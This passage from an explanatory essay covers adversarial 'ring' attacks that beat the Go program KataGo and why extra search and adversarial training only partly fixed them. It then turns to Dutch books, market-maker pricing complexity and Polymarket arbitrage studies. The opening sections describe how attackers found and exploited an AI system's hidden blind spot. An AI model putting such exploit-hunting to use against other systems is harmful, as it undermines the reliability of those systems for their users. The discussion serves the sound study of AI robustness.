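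Another adversary exploited a weakness that didn't involve rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly, then used the rule against repeating a position to rescue a group that had seemed lost. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them. But the defender learned to handle only the rings it had seen, not slightly different ones, though people find them all about equally easy to handle.

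The most recent network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo has since released a transformer network of its own. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, its analysis is significantly stronger and it misreads complicated fights less often. The announcement doesn't mention ring attacks. The earlier transformer lost to them, so the new design alone is no reason to think KataGo is now safe.

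### Why more search was not enough

Search corrects the network's errors only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until late in the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the adversary captured the ring. When the capture is further away, almost every position the search examines gets the same wrong estimate, so averaging a million of them doesn't remove the error.

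The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. If five moves look plausible at each turn, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten moves. The network also guides which moves the search examines, so the search may miss the moves that would reveal the danger. A comment on *Beyond the Board* similarly suggests that the attacks delay the collapse until it is too many steps away for the network to detect.

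More search helped KataGo somewhat. Raising its visits from 4,096 to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, cut the adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent. With unlimited search, KataGo would find the capture.

KataGo never learned about rings in training, probably because it played against itself. Both sides had the same blind spot, so neither attacked the other's rings, and KataGo didn't lose games for building them.

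### Losing a game and accepting a Dutch book

KataGo's estimates are inaccurate here, but they may still be coherent. If it estimates a 0.99 chance of winning and a 0.01 chance of losing, the two add up to 1. Suppose a bookmaker who knows about the ring attack charges KataGo 0.99 for a bet that pays 1 if KataGo wins. At 4,096 visits, the bookmaker makes 0.99 in the 97.3 per cent of games that the adversary wins and loses 0.01 in the rest, for an average profit of about 0.96. This isn't a Dutch book, because the bookmaker still loses money when KataGo wins.

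The rules of Go determine whether a player can capture a given ring, so a logically omniscient player wouldn't make this mistake. In that respect, it resembles misjudging the digits of a secret prime. But nobody built the weakness into KataGo, and the attackers didn't know about it before they started. They had to find it by experiment, which was possible because they had a copy of the network. Pelrine then beat bots whose networks the team didn't have, so an attacker might be able to practise on a similar system instead.

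A player also can't refuse to continue without losing the game, whereas an agent can usually decline a bet.

KataGo is clearly not efficient relative to people who know the trick. A spectator who sees it ignore a threat to a ring of stones shouldn't assume the move is better than it looks, as they would with a strange move by a chess program. If "more capable" means better on average, a more capable system can still make serious mistakes that weaker players predict.

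This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns strong and general optimisation. KataGo only plays Go, and its network stays fixed between games, so it plays the same way after losing to the trick a hundred times. A novice can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation, and a general machine might notice it after a few defeats or read about it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could similarly update themselves while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. Even then, the machine could lose the first few games, which would be enough for a bookmaker if the stakes were high.

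### Pricing many contracts at once

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay 1 dollar if a claim turns out true. The price works like a credence. Many claims are logically connected, such as the claim that a candidate will win an election and the claim that she will win by at least five points.

One way to keep all the prices coherent is to have a single program quote them. The economist Robin Hanson designed a widely used method, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes. Let q_w be the total amount the program will have to pay traders if world w turns out to be the actual one. The program calculates

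C = b × ln(sum over all worlds w of e^(q_w / b))

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The number b determines how much money it takes to move the prices. The price of a claim is the share of the sum that comes from worlds where the claim is true.

Suppose there are two claims, A and B, and b is 100. Before anyone trades, each of the four worlds has a price of 0.25. A trader buys 100 shares in "A or B" for 82.80. The price of "A or B" rises from 0.75 to 0.89, and the price of A rises from 0.50 to 0.59, although nobody has traded shares in A. The prices are always coherent because they come from one probability distribution.

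But with 100 basic claims, the sum has about 10^30 terms. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that calculating these prices is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the worlds that satisfy a list of statements. This is true even if the program severely restricts what traders can bet on.

Suppose a trader buys a huge number of shares in every statement on a list. The worlds where all the statements are true then dominate the sum, so the total charge depends on how many such worlds there are. If b is 100, doubling the number of these worlds would raise the charge by about 69. A program that could calculate the charge quickly could therefore count these worlds quickly. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider class of pricing methods.

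Chen and colleagues also found betting languages in which a computer can match traders' orders in polynomial time but can't efficiently calculate the scoring rule's prices. A market can avoid the hard calculation by letting traders set the prices, but then nothing guarantees that the prices will be coherent.

### Contradictory prices on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large prediction market, works this way. Traders post offers, and most linked questions trade separately. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for contradictions in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They covered 17,218 yes-or-no questions and 86 million bids, and estimated how much traders had made from three kinds of inconsistency:

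| Inconsistency | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" prices for one question don't add up to 1 | $10.6 million |
| "Yes" prices for all possible outcomes of one event don't add up to 1 | $29.0 million |
| Prices in two logically linked markets conflict | $0.1 million |

The most successful account made about 2 million dollars from 4,049 transactions.

To find linked markets, the researchers asked a language model which combinations of answers were possible for each pair of markets. Among 46,360 pairs about the American election, it flagged 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check left 374 of these, and the researchers confirmed 13 by hand. They reduced each market to at most five outcomes and looked only at pairs, so the small profit in the last row isn't evidence against longer or better-hidden contradictions.

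The other two estimates may be far too high. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each trader's purchases over about an hour. A trader who bought "yes" at 0.40 and, after the price moved, bought "no" at 0.50 would appear to have made a safe profit of 0.10, but was exposed to risk between the two purchases.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used stricter rules. They counted a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares and exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds. They also left out the first kind of inconsistency, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy "yes" at 0.40 as an offer to sell "no" at 0.60, which normally keeps the two sides consistent. For the same 12 months, they estimated a profit of $291,424, about a hundredth of the $29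 million in the table.

Even a genuine arbitrage on Polymarket needn't be a Dutch book against anyone. Suppose three candidates are running, and Ann, Bob and Carol each sell a share in a different one, for 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. A buyer pays 0.95 for all three shares and is certain to receive 1. If Ann's candidate wins, she loses 0.60, while Bob and Carol keep 0.30 and 0.25. The three sellers always lose 0.05 in total, but none is certain to lose, and each may have coherent credences. The inconsistency is in the group, as it was with the company board that voted in a circle.

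### How quickly traders closed the gaps

In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) recorded the best offers for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found only seven usable gaps within a single market, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Their system took about four to five seconds to check every market, so it would have missed many shorter gaps.

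Contradictions between markets were more common. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a bet on it winning by that margin should never cost more than a bet on it winning. Cheng and colleagues found 290 usable violations of such rules, mostly near the end of games. The median duration was 16 seconds and the median return was about 1 per cent. In over three-quarters of them, a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents.

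Other gaps stayed open much longer. In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found that 366 of 624 gaps lasted at least 50 minutes. One reason may be that Polymarket's conversion tool works in only one direction. With three candidates, "no" shares in the first two pay as much as 1 dollar plus a "yes" share in the third, and a trader can immediately exchange the two "no" shares for the dollar and the "yes" share. Over 98 per cent of the gaps called for the reverse exchange, which the tool doesn't offer. To profit from those, a trader usually has to hold a complete set of shares until the event is over. If the set costs 98 cents and pays 1 dollar a year later, a savings account that pays 4 per cent is a better investment, so a trader who sees the gap may still have no reason to exploit it.

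These prices contain errors that one person with a simple program can predict, even though the market draws on far more information. But traders can profit by correcting the errors, so they have a reason to keep looking for them. The median profit from using the conversion tool fell from about 1 dollar in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026. Gebele and colleagues think growing competition may explain this, though the mix of markets also changed.
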